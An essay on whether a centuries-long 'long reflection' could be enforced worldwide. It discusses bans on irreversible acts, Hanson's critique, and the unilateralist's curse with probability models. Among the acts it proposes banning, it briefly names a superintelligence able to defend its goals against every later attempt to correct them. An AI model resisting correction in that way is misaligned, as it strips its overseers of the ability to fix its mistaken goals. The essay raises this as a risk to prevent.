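# Enforcing civilization-wide restraint during a long reflection

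## What a long reflection would ask everyone to refrain from

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything it could not undo. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed it in the late 2010s, and most descriptions have it lasting centuries or more. People would first make the world safe from extinction and comparable disasters, then spend a long time in argument and research, and only afterwards settle other star systems, redesign the human body and mind, or commit their descendants to one kind of future. Philosophers have written much more about whether this order is wise than about whether anyone could enforce it worldwide.

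### Ord's version and MacAskill's

Ord set out his version in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, for instance through a collapse it could not recover from or a tyranny it could not end. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his estimate of that risk over the next hundred years as one in six. His strategy is to reduce the risk and keep it low, a condition he calls existential security, and then to begin reflecting.

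In an interview with Fitch, Ord described the reflection as a public conversation that could last for centuries. Nobody would have to join, and he expected many people to have other projects. Participants would ask how to govern a growing number of planets, whether people should be free to alter their basic ways of being in different directions, and whether the resulting civilisations would need a constitution to keep them from destroying one another. In the book, Ord asks for sufficient confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each bold and possibly irreversible step, not for everything to wait until the philosophers have finished. The restraint could therefore loosen one act at a time.

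*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described an earlier, more ambitious version. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, in a world with almost no extinction risk and far more intelligence than ours. Nobody would move to the stars in the meantime. In another interview he suggested the debate might last a million years. He wanted society to commit itself only to things that look good on nearly any moral view, such as more knowledge and more empathy. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would judge right and wrong themselves, at least at first.

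MacAskill has since become less attached to the particular scheme. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he writes of "many centuries" before spreading across the stars, a passage quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. In *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he treats the long reflection as one candidate for a good waystation, meaning a state of society from which people could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what it looks like. Other writers have proposed different lengths, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists figures from centuries to a million years.

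### The case for waiting

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People in every past society held moral views, often with great confidence, that later generations found abhorrent.
2. People today are probably no exception.
3. Anyone who settled other star systems now would copy today's errors across an enormous number of lives, and might never be able to correct them.
4. A long period of argument and research would remove at least some of those errors.
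5. Set against the length of the future, the delay costs little.

MacAskill illustrates the opening premise with Aristotle, who was deeply committed to moral questions and still thought slavery justified because it let some people live well. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent restatement of the case by a blogger at Forethought, applies this to space settlement. Settlers might have spread slavery across the galaxy a few hundred years ago or segregation sixty years ago, and they might spread factory farming today.

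The same essay also argues that a civilisation could lose nearly all the value within its reach without anyone being cruel. This would happen if pleasure is what matters and the civilisation fills the galaxy with satisfied desires instead. Theories of population ethics can disagree even more sharply. Totalism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, so it may favour huge numbers of barely happy minds. A critical-level view counts a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so on that view the totalist's best world could be worse than an empty one.

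Much depends on premise 4. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the worry with MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and the present is a lucky stretch, a thousand more years might reverse the gains. MacAskill replied that progress is not random, because good arguments influence what people believe, but he conceded that they are probably a weak force. If so, the conditions of the reflection matter a great deal, since propaganda or fear of the authorities could easily outweigh good arguments. *For A Deep Reflection* answers the worry more briefly, arguing that anyone who thinks more reflection would not help should want less of it than people do now, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present amount were exactly right. I think this argument establishes rather little.

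It supports giving these matters somewhat more thought than people do now, but doesn't settle whether the gains run out after fifty years or ten thousand.

For premise 5, MacAskill compares the reflection with the time a person takes before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. The comparison assumes that the interval is safe, which is why Ord puts existential security first. It also assumes that delay itself does little harm, but some moral views count it as a heavy loss.

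Unlike older versions of the proposal, *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted reflection will achieve more than humans could in 1,000 years, so it prefers the name "deep reflection". If that is right, the restraint would have to hold for a much shorter time. But AI would also speed up engineering, so more actors would become able to take irreversible actions while the reflection was still going on.

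### Acts that nobody could undo

A strictly irreversible act is one that no later effort could undo. People could in principle undo a hard-to-reverse change, but only at very great expense. A century of technological and cultural change falls into this second category. Returning the world to how it was before cars, for example, would be physically possible but ruinous. People disagree about how far a long reflection would have to restrict hard-to-reverse changes as well as irreversible acts, and the economist Robin Hanson has called the whole proposal a "crazy bad idea".

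Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Lock-in is a state in which some values, rules or rulers become practically impossible to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, borrows a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This definition covers cases where the people in charge could still change course but almost certainly will not.

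Four acts or outcomes appear again and again as candidates for prohibition:

- **Self-replicating probes sent to other stars.** These are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find at their destination, and one that left fast enough would stay ahead of any pursuer.
- **Superintelligence that nobody can correct.** A system able to defend its goals against every later attempt to change them would settle the future according to those goals, including any its makers gave it by mistake.
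- **Permanent rule by one group.** Rulers with AI in place of soldiers and police would no longer depend on the cooperation of the people they governed.
- **Deliberate signals to extraterrestrials.** A radio message travels at the speed of light, so nobody could overtake it or take back what it revealed.

Physics makes the probe and the signal irreversible. Whether the other two can be reversed depends on the balance of power. On a strict reading, permanent rule by one group might not count as irreversible, because the rulers could always decide to step down. The proposal's defenders include it anyway, with good reason. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would matter little to people living under such an institution that it could in principle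 change.

Other lists differ slightly. Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher who wrote *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), includes among "effectively irreversible" processes sending microbes to seed life in distant star systems and founding independent colonies that could expand further. MacAskill's own examples of value lock-in, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports them, include establishing a world government, so using one to enforce the waiting could itself lock in values.

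A long reflection may need a rule against launching interstellar probes, even though nobody can yet build one that travels close to the speed of light. MacAskill thinks the ability could arrive surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate research. He estimates that sending small craft at that speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. One hour of that output equals about two billion years of humanity's present energy consumption, but spread evenly over the Milky Way's hundred billion or so stars, it comes to roughly a week of present world energy use per star. A breakaway group launching a single probe would therefore need only a tiny share of the energy used by a programme of galactic settlement.

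### Why one breach is enough

Launching one self-replicating probe would defeat the purpose of refraining from irreversible acts, even if every other government and company on Earth kept its word. Most collective efforts still work when some participants cheat. If countries responsible for nine-tenths of a pollutant cut their emissions and the rest refuse, for example, the air still gets much cleaner.

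A few ordinary projects are somewhat like this. The smallpox eradication campaign succeeded even though the disease could have returned from any one country that failed to stamp it out. But health workers could contain an outbreak by vaccinating the people around it and then carry on with the campaign, whereas no similar remedy exists after a strictly irreversible act.

The longer a reflection lasts, the lower the annual risk of a breach must be. Suppose people want at most a one-in-ten chance of any breach over T years, and the annual chance p is constant. Then (1 − p)^T must be at least 0.9. For 1,000 years, p can be no higher than about one in 9,500. If twenty independent actors are equally likely to commit a breach, each must stay below about one in 190,000 a year. MacAskill's 10,000 years would make both limits ten times stricter, while for a reflection that AI had compressed into a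 decade, the limit on p would be about one in 95. Real risks would not stay constant, since they might fall as monitoring improved or rise as the technology became cheaper. Even so, the length of the reflection matters at least as much to its enforcement as the number of people who might defect.

The number of capable actors depends on how power is distributed. In a multipolar world, several independent powers coexist and none can dictate to the rest, so each has to hold back and make sure its own companies and citizens do too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite arrangement, with a single decision-making agency at the top, a singleton.

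Lukas Gloor criticises the related assumption that it is enough to make sure there are later generations, because they will sort out moral questions. He says that if careful and open-minded people end up in control, most bad futures will already have been averted. He fears that things could unexpectedly pass a point of no return before such people have any say. Gloor was criticising the priority that some people give to preventing extinction, but his point applies equally to the long reflection, which brings benefits only if nobody pre-empts its conclusions.

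A restraint regime consists of the rules against irreversible acts and whatever monitors and enforces them. A breach is a forbidden irreversible act or the decisive preparation for one. Preparation has to count because it may be impossible to stop a fast probe after it launches.

Such a regime would need a list of forbidden acts, a way to detect breaches, a way to stop them, and someone entitled to do so. Parts of the list have already been suggested. For example, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that new space laws and treaties make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Detection would have to work against people who hide what they are doing, and early enough for someone to act. Stopping a breach might mean cutting off power or materials, or using force. Being able to stop a breach is different from being entitled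 to, since a government could have the means to destroy another country's spacecraft on the launch pad but no authority that the other country, or anyone else, had agreed to.

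## How much would have to be forbidden

People who want a long reflection usually have a handful of dramatic acts in mind, such as launching a self-replicating probe. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argued that the list could not stay that short, because ordinary life keeps producing changes that nobody could afford to undo. His reasoning, premise by premise:

1. Many small local choices are correlated. People in different places make similar choices at similar times, and their expectations and wishes move together too.
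2. Within a few decades these choices add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would cost an enormous amount, even where reversal is possible in principle.
3. A long reflection has to prevent changes that are irreversible in practice.
4. So it has to prevent ordinary social change for centuries or longer.
5. That takes global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than people need to prevent a few exceptional, localised disasters such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts or pandemics.
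6. Coordination on that scale would deserve the name "world government".

Hanson also suspects that such a regime might never end, but his point about scope would stand even if it did.

Premises 1 and 2 have plenty of historical support. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states and rigid social hierarchies should follow. Families planted a little more, their neighbours did the same, and eventually there were too many people to feed any other way. Dependence on cars developed similarly, but in only decades. AI may make people's choices even more correlated. If large parts of a population consult the same or similar AI systems about important decisions, those decisions will share the systems' biases, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). Culturally diverse models or distrust of algorithms might weaken this effect.

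Human tools barely changed for tens of thousands of years, but nobody had to enforce that stasis, because nobody had the means to end it quickly. Plenty of people today vote for less change, but people in a long reflection would have advanced technology and daily reasons to use it.

Premise 5 is plausible because the change comes from the choices of so many people. A government that wants to prevent a nuclear war can watch the missiles and the few people who command them, but no such group is responsible when families get smaller or a language dies out. An authority that wanted to stop those things would have to alter the choices of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and keep doing so for centuries.

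That leaves premise 3, on which Hanson and the people he criticises are closer than his title suggests. He allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to gain time for especially important decisions. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that life and progress in most areas would continue, and offers the Renaissance as a model. They still disagree about duration, since Ord has centuries in mind, and about whether restraint would stay confined to a few areas.

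### What growth does to the proposal

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future. They say these institutions systematically produce economic growth, which produces radical change.

If output grows 3% a year, it doubles about every twenty-three years and is about 369 times as large after 200 years (1.03^200; Goldstein and Salib give "roughly 360"). Growth of 1% a year would multiply it sevenfold. To keep output from more than doubling in 200 years, someone would have to hold growth below about 0.35% a year everywhere. Goldstein and Salib conclude that people could spend a 200-year reflection preparing for such change only if they first blocked it.

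The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion again relies on premise 3. A society could become 369 times richer without launching a probe or handing itself over to a permanent ruler, and its wealth might help it reflect better. MacAskill seems to think so, since in Forethought's *Viatopia* he lists material abundance and technological capability among the things a society should want before it chooses a direction.

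Growth causes a different problem by making irreversible acts easier. If energy use grew as fast as output, the energy needed per star, a week of current world consumption as implied by MacAskill's estimate, would equal only twenty-seven minutes of world consumption after 200 years. A company using a thousandth of the world's energy could then supply enough for one star in nineteen days. Energy use has tended to grow more slowly than output, so these times would fall by less.

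### Three readings of the proposal

Goldstein and Salib are unsure what the long reflection would be in practice, and they consider three possibilities.

If a long reflection means blocking growth, they ask whether it would require bans on space colonisation and AI development. They consider this reading illiberal. They would rather hand out property rights in space, even to whoever arrives first, and let trade redistribute them, though they wonder whether the resulting growth would be compatible with a long reflection. Blocking growth would take very heavy enforcement, because every firm that invests and every laboratory that invents something useful would be a possible offender. The enforcement would also have to cover small countries. A country that began with 1% of world output and grew at 3% a year while everyone else stood still would, after 200 years, produce nearly four times as much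 as the rest of the world combined.

Perhaps liberal society already is the long reflection, since people have been arguing about what is valuable and revising their conclusions for several centuries, through elections and markets as well as books. On this reading there is nothing to enforce, but there is also no protection against a breach, because a society can debate its values very well and still contain a company that launches a probe. Goldstein and Salib ask what new process proponents of a long reflection want, and the obvious answer is the prohibition itself. Liberal states have long put some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, and Goldstein and Salib recommend doing so again for certain rules about AI, with the American Bill of Rights as a precedent. A liberal constitution could forbid a few acts in the same way, but it would have to bind everyone on Earth.

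The remaining possibility is to have a superintelligence do the thinking, since it might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. The wait would be short, but enforcement would still be needed. Beforehand, someone would have to stop rivals from rushing out a superintelligence that nobody could correct. Afterwards, people might find its conclusions bizarre. Goldstein and Salib see an illiberal option, which is to make society obey, and a liberal one, in which the AI argues its case in public and has no special power to carry it out. Making society obey would mean enforcing a whole programme of required actions, which is far more than a list of prohibitions. If the AI has to persuade people, the prohibitions must stay until it succeeds, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could win much support for ideas far from what people already believe.

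### Forbidding only what nobody could undo

Defenders of the long reflection usually answer Hanson by rejecting premise 3. They would forbid strictly irreversible acts but tolerate hard-to-reverse changes, as long as society kept some ability to find out the truth and correct its course.

This narrow ban needs a clear boundary, and irreversibility alone doesn't give one. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. But if a change counted as reversible whenever people could undo it, whatever the cost, hardly anything short of extinction would be irreversible. The boundary therefore has to depend partly on the cost of reversal.

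Sunstein describes an approach from environmental economics based on option value, which is the value of keeping choices open while the future is uncertain. Option value gives a reason to forbid a probe launch that would prevent anyone from deciding later what to do with a star system, but only a weak reason to forbid a new kind of car. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* has a stricter test. An effect passes if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. MacAskill devised the test to answer the worry that the effects of present actions will wash out, but it would also greatly shorten a list of prohibitions. The death of a particular language would fail the test because nobody can say whether it makes the distant future better or worse.

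But MacAskill himself has asked for more than the narrow ban. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, quotes passages in which he wants to prevent smaller-scale lock-ins too, and suggests international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous. MacAskill argues that without intervention, cultural evolution will decide the outcome, and the ideologies that produce the most military power will suppress the others. Unlike a rule about probes, a population limit is something that someone would have to enforce against parents or migrants.

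### Five hard cases

Asteroid mining looks safe enough to permit. It would use up ore permanently, but an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated iron ore reserves. The difficulty is exponential growth. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes that people develop at most an eighth of the solar system and leave the rest alone. An economy that has used an eighth is three doublings away from using everything, which at 3% growth leaves about seventy years to change course. Under the proposal, the limit would be adopted very early, before any business depends on breaking it. A narrow ban would not cover mining itself, at least until the industry came near such a limit. But it would have to cover what the miners built, since a firm with power and furnaces in the asteroid belt could assemble a probe far from any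 inspector.

Radical life extension is physically reversible, because a government could withdraw the treatment. Few governments would, since people who had expected to live would start dying. One argument for a ban is that moral views change partly because old voters and rulers die and younger ones replace them. Hanson partly answers this in his review, though he is discussing AI there. He argues that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, as do the values of individuals within one lifetime. A ban would also be very hard to defend in public, because it would ask people to accept death from old age, even after dementia was cured, until philosophers finished a debate. The narrow ban doesn't cover life extension, though its prohibition on permanent rule would still apply to an ageless dictator.

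A crewed settlement on Mars would become harder to control as it grew. Governments on Earth could evacuate a base of a hundred people who lived on supplies from home, but not a city of a million with its own factories. Such a city could also launch probes while anyone sent to stop it was still months away. Peppiatt's list of effectively irreversible processes includes independent colonies able to expand further, so regulation should probably focus on independence. A narrow ban could allow the settlement but require inspections of its heavy industry, though people born on Mars might not feel bound by a promise their grandparents made on Earth.

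Digital minds are AI systems, or emulations of human brains, that might have experiences of their own. A company could delete a billion of them in seconds, but if they can suffer or want to go on living, that would be killing on an enormous scale and could be unacceptable. Digital minds would also affect the debate directly. Goldstein and Salib observe that AIs are cheap to copy and that their makers can shape their preferences, so if each had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power would win elections. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that do a particular person's bidding, capping AIs' total share of votes, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce. A strict list would include none of these rules, because making a digital mind is not strictly irreversible.

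A new AI model that reshapes culture comes closest to what worries Hanson, because no individual act looks like a breach. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs in what they write, and then learn from people who have read it. It hypothesizes that a population will eventually converge on false beliefs and find them hard to give up. The supporting analysis found sudden but sustained drops in diversity after the release of new versions of GPT, which is evidence for the loop but falls far short of showing that a population could become unable to change its mind. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal focus, which suggests that such changes are reversible. But an effect that fades after one conversation might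 not fade in somebody who has ten a day. A narrow ban could not prevent any of these effects. A ban broad enough to do so would have to license every widely used model according to its expected influence on opinion, and whoever issued the licences would have a great deal of influence over the debate.

A narrow ban would permit all five, with inspections of the mines and Mars. It would keep the stars unclaimed until people had decided what to do with them. It would do much less for the quality of the decision, since by then voters somebody had manufactured might outnumber the people deciding, or those people might have come to think alike because they all consulted the same few models.

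I don't think this means those dangers need worldwide prohibitions too. If one country lets a company buy its elections with digital voters, the others can still deliberate, and may learn from the example, whereas nobody can retrieve a probe once one country has launched it. So national law, even with its usual failures, could handle much of what the narrow ban leaves out. This works only while the failures stay within one country, which they would not if they involved an AI model that everyone uses.

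### What each addition to the list costs

The table compares three lists of different lengths. The middle one is the narrow ban plus some of the rules that the hard cases and MacAskill's own remarks suggest.

| List | What it forbids | Who could break it | What enforcers would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Interstellar probes, uncorrectable superintelligence, permanent rule by one group, deliberate signals to extraterrestrials | At first, mainly governments and large companies | Launch sites, large computing centres, powerful transmitters, attempts to seize power |
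| Middle | Also uninspected industry beyond Earth, unlimited AI voters, countries above a population limit | Also mining firms, settlers, legislatures, migrants and parents | Also distant factories, electoral rolls, borders and births |
| Wide | Any change too expensive to undo, including most economic growth | Nearly everyone | Investment, research, media, family life |

The wide list would be by far the most intrusive, but it would be less vulnerable to individual cheating. One firm that exceeds its investment quota does no lasting harm, so enforcers need only keep the total down, as traffic police do with speeding. The narrow list would intrude on few people, but a single successful launch would defeat it. If growth raised the number of capable actors from twenty to two thousand, the limit on each actor's annual chance of a breach during a thousand-year reflection would fall from one in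 190,000 to about one in 19 million.

The narrow ban is tolerable because it leaves growth alone, but growth keeps adding to the number of people it has to restrain. Enforcement starts out light and becomes more intrusive each decade, perhaps until it requires nearly as much inspection as the wide ban. The wide ban imposes an enormous burden from the first day but might hold down the number of capable actors.

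Either list would also need a procedure for additions, because nobody can name in advance every irreversible act that later technology will allow. Whoever decided what to add would hold considerable power, even if the list were short. Ord suggests in a note to *The Precipice* that people might delay choices that would close off many others, or require a large supermajority for them.

A shorter reflection would ease most of these problems. Over ten years, 3% annual growth would raise output by only about a third, and the correlated changes that Hanson describes would barely have begun to accumulate. But if the AI that shortened the reflection also raised growth to 30% a year, output would reach nearly fourteen times its starting level in the same decade.

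## Why one well-meaning dissenter can be enough: the unilateralist's curse

If the first actors able to launch a self-replicating probe turn out to be careful and kind, that will help a long reflection less than its supporters may hope. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of people who all want what is best for everyone will do harmful things too often if any one of them can act alone, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. The members of the group make different mistakes about what an act would lead to, and the person who goes ahead tends to be the one who has overestimated its value most.

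A clear example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A second case involves information. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release dangerous technical knowledge.

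### The model

Suppose N people can each carry out some act, and each wants to do so only if it would make the world better. The act has a true value V*, where zero means the world would be no better or worse. Nobody knows V*, so each person relies on an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

If V* is negative, nobody should act. Let p be the chance that one person's error is large enough to make the act look good anyway. That person holds back with probability 1 − p, and if the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

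P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues use the example of V* = −1, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly acts if their error is more than one standard deviation too high, so p is about 0.16. The act happens 58% of the time with five people and 97% with twenty. The other rows of the table use the same formula for worse acts.

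| True value of the act | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 74% |

Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it. But underestimates hardly matter, because if an act is good and four people out of five wrongly reject it, the fifth does it anyway. If the act is bad, each additional person makes it more likely that someone will do it. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group's collective judgment can be very accurate even when its members are only somewhat reliable. Here, though, the most optimistic member decides, regardless of the group's average opinion.

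The bottom row is probably the most relevant to a long reflection. Claiming the stars before anyone knows what to do with them could be a terrible mistake, and few altruists would make it. The chance that at least one actor would do so is less than 3% with twenty governments, but 74% with a thousand capable actors. Falling costs could produce that many actors. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) describes a method of geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, that would be cheap enough for possibly most governments, as well as hundreds of companies, organisations and even rich individuals.

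Real people seem to behave roughly as the model assumes. *It Only Takes One*, by Lewis and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it. People usually imposed it too often, because they acted when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome made them more cautious, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This gives some reason to trust five governments with the power to launch probes, but much less reason to trust a thousand companies.

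### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe three ways of following it. Under this principle, people who are acting for the common good, and who could each act alone, should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

Under the collective deliberation model, people share their data and reasoning, hoping to agree. This can be slow and expensive, and the people concerned may not know of one another. When the dispute is about whether to release information, they cannot settle it by releasing that information to everyone. People also often still disagree after hearing everything.

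The meta-rationality model asks each person to correct for the situation they are in. Such a person would reason that their estimate only matters if nobody else acts, and that if nobody else acts, the others must all think it's a bad idea. Sensible bidders make the same adjustment at auctions to avoid what economists call the winner's curse, where the winner is often whoever has overestimated the prize most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the act's true value is itself drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1.

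Under the moral deference model, people can keep their own opinions but must leave the decision to the group. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for who decides will work, even leaving it to the tallest person. Better rules are to obey existing laws, to hold a majority vote, or to imagine how a vote would go when a real one is impossible. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines.

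For five people and a true value of −1, the same assumptions give these results:

| What the five people do | Chance that the bad act happens |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% |
| The tallest decides | 16% |
| Each acts only if their estimate is above about 1.1 | 8% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 1% |

Voting does nearly as well as sharing everything, and it gets better as the group grows. With twenty voters, the chance that a majority votes for the bad act is less than one in ten thousand. But everyone has to accept the result. If one of the five ignores the vote and acts on a private estimate, the chance that the bad act happens goes back up to about 17%.

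*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often forget the curse applies only to naive agents. In its example, fifteen altruists each decide whether to publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each one's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful paper would be published 99% of the time. Rational altruists would notice that their choice matters only when the other fourteen stay silent, which suggests that the paper is harmful. But if everyone reasoned this way and stayed silent, the silence would no longer be evidence of anything. The solution is for each person with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, about 15% in this example. A harmful paper would then be published 43% of the time, and a beneficial one would stay unpublished 18% of the time. With a majority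 vote, a harmful paper would be published less than 2% of the time.

So rationality helps, but not nearly as much as voting. It would help more if people thought a mistaken act was much worse than a mistaken delay. If there are very many altruists and each publishes only if at least 70% sure, the harmful paper comes out about 12% of the time. If they need to be more than 75% sure, nobody publishes alone, because nobody's impression is that reliable. People considering a strictly irreversible act ought to set the bar at least that high, provided they agree that waiting does little harm. An altruist who thinks every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of value would set it much lower.

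The evidence is mixed on whether people reason this way. The same essay cites research on US federal auctions, where firms' bids were impressively rational. People do worse in the laboratory. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) lists average bids from experiments that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994. When people were exposed to the winner's curse, they bid 3.78, though the rational bid was about 3.00. When they could learn nothing new from winning, they bid 2.03, and the rational bid was about 2.00. This suggests that they could do the arithmetic but didn't consider what winning would imply. A firm that overpays can bid less next time, but nobody can practise a strictly irreversible act.

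The curse also works in reverse when each member of a group has a veto. Suppose twenty governments had to agree unanimously to end a long reflection, ending it had a true value of +1, and their errors were the same as before. There would be a 97% chance that at least one would wrongly refuse. Ord's suggestion of a large supermajority avoids most of this problem. If fourteen of the twenty had to agree, they would wrongly block an act with a value of +1 about 3% of the time, and would approve one with a value of −1 only about once in ten million votes.

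### Dissenters who turned out to be right

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Dissidents often started what people now regard as progress, against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought that leaking them would do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also admitted it was embarrassing that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

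"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several explanations for why past defiance seems to have turned out well. People may remember the successful dissenters better than the failures. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky. Many separate acts of defiance may have been parts of one large bet on science and innovation, so their repeated success would not show that they were wise. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, but if people are still too deferential, the principle could make things worse.

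*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends dissent more firmly. It argues that people who act alone already have to overcome loyalty to their friends, punishment by the authorities and the difficulty of finding anything better than what exists. A general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles and slow progress nearly everywhere. Its examples of dissenters include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers and should debate them directly rather than invoke a vague rule.

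Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the model but thinks that institutions already deal with the problem in most cases. A drug researcher should send a promising molecule forward even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to find them. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but society benefits from letting them try. A single city is unlikely to cool the planet while the rest of the world objects, because governments negotiate over such decisions. He expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and launching an interstellar probe would fit all three. Institutions also improve by learning from earlier failures, but they could not do that with a probe launch because one failure would be enough to do the damage.

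The case for lone dissent depends on people being able to abandon bad ideas. Suppose that one idea in ten is good and produces a gain of 100, while people can drop each of the other nine after losing 1. Trying all ten then produces a net gain of 91. If each bad idea instead does permanent damage of 100, trying all ten produces a net loss of 800. Astronomers could check Galileo's claims and reject them if he was wrong, and a hospital that tried hand-washing could stop. Once someone launches a fast probe, other people can't reverse that decision. Stanislav Petrov is also celebrated for acting on his own judgment, but he did so to prevent something irreversible. In 1983, as a Soviet officer, he judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack.

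One reader who commented on the essay thought that the curse was "good until it suddenly isn't", and another replied that every age could have said the same. That reply is fair against general anxiety about technology, since people have feared most inventions and usually survived them. But the case for banning strictly irreversible acts depends on what people could physically undo, not on whether this century is special. Under such a ban, people who wanted to settle the galaxy could keep arguing for it throughout the reflection, and could persuade everyone else if they were right.

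Another comment sums up this arrangement as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Independent thinking matters too, because the reflection might reach the wrong conclusions if a restraint regime made people afraid to argue for settlement. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) shows, in a model of how beliefs spread among scientists, that a tendency to conform can sometimes lead them to worse beliefs.

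Deference can also help the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where society would prefer that each boss do as he pleases so that the cartel falls apart. A few governments that controlled every launch site could likewise use the principle to stay united against everyone else. A vote among those governments might also be biased, because it would leave out any countries that could have built rockets but decided against interstellar travel long ago. A wider vote would fix this, but it might include people who knew much less about the technology.

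### How long restraint would last

The model covers a single decision, whereas a long reflection would give each actor a new chance to break the rules every year. Suppose that N actors each commit a breach with a yearly probability of h, independently of one another. The probability that nobody does so for T years is (1 − h)^(NT), and when h is small this is very close to:

P(restraint lasts) ≈ e^(−hNT)

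If h is one in a million, there are 1,000 actors and the reflection lasts 1,000 years, then hNT = 1 and restraint has a 37% chance of surviving. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if many people had the means to end it. The formula gives a median time before the first breach of about 0.7/(hN), or 700 years here.

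For a 99% chance of success, hNT can be no more than −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. With 1,000 actors and 1,000 years, h must therefore be below about one in 100 million, a hundred times lower than before. If h stayed at its earlier value of one in a million and the number of actors started at 1,000 and grew by 2% a year, Sotos's correction for growth gives a 37% chance that restraint survives about 152 years, instead of 1,000.

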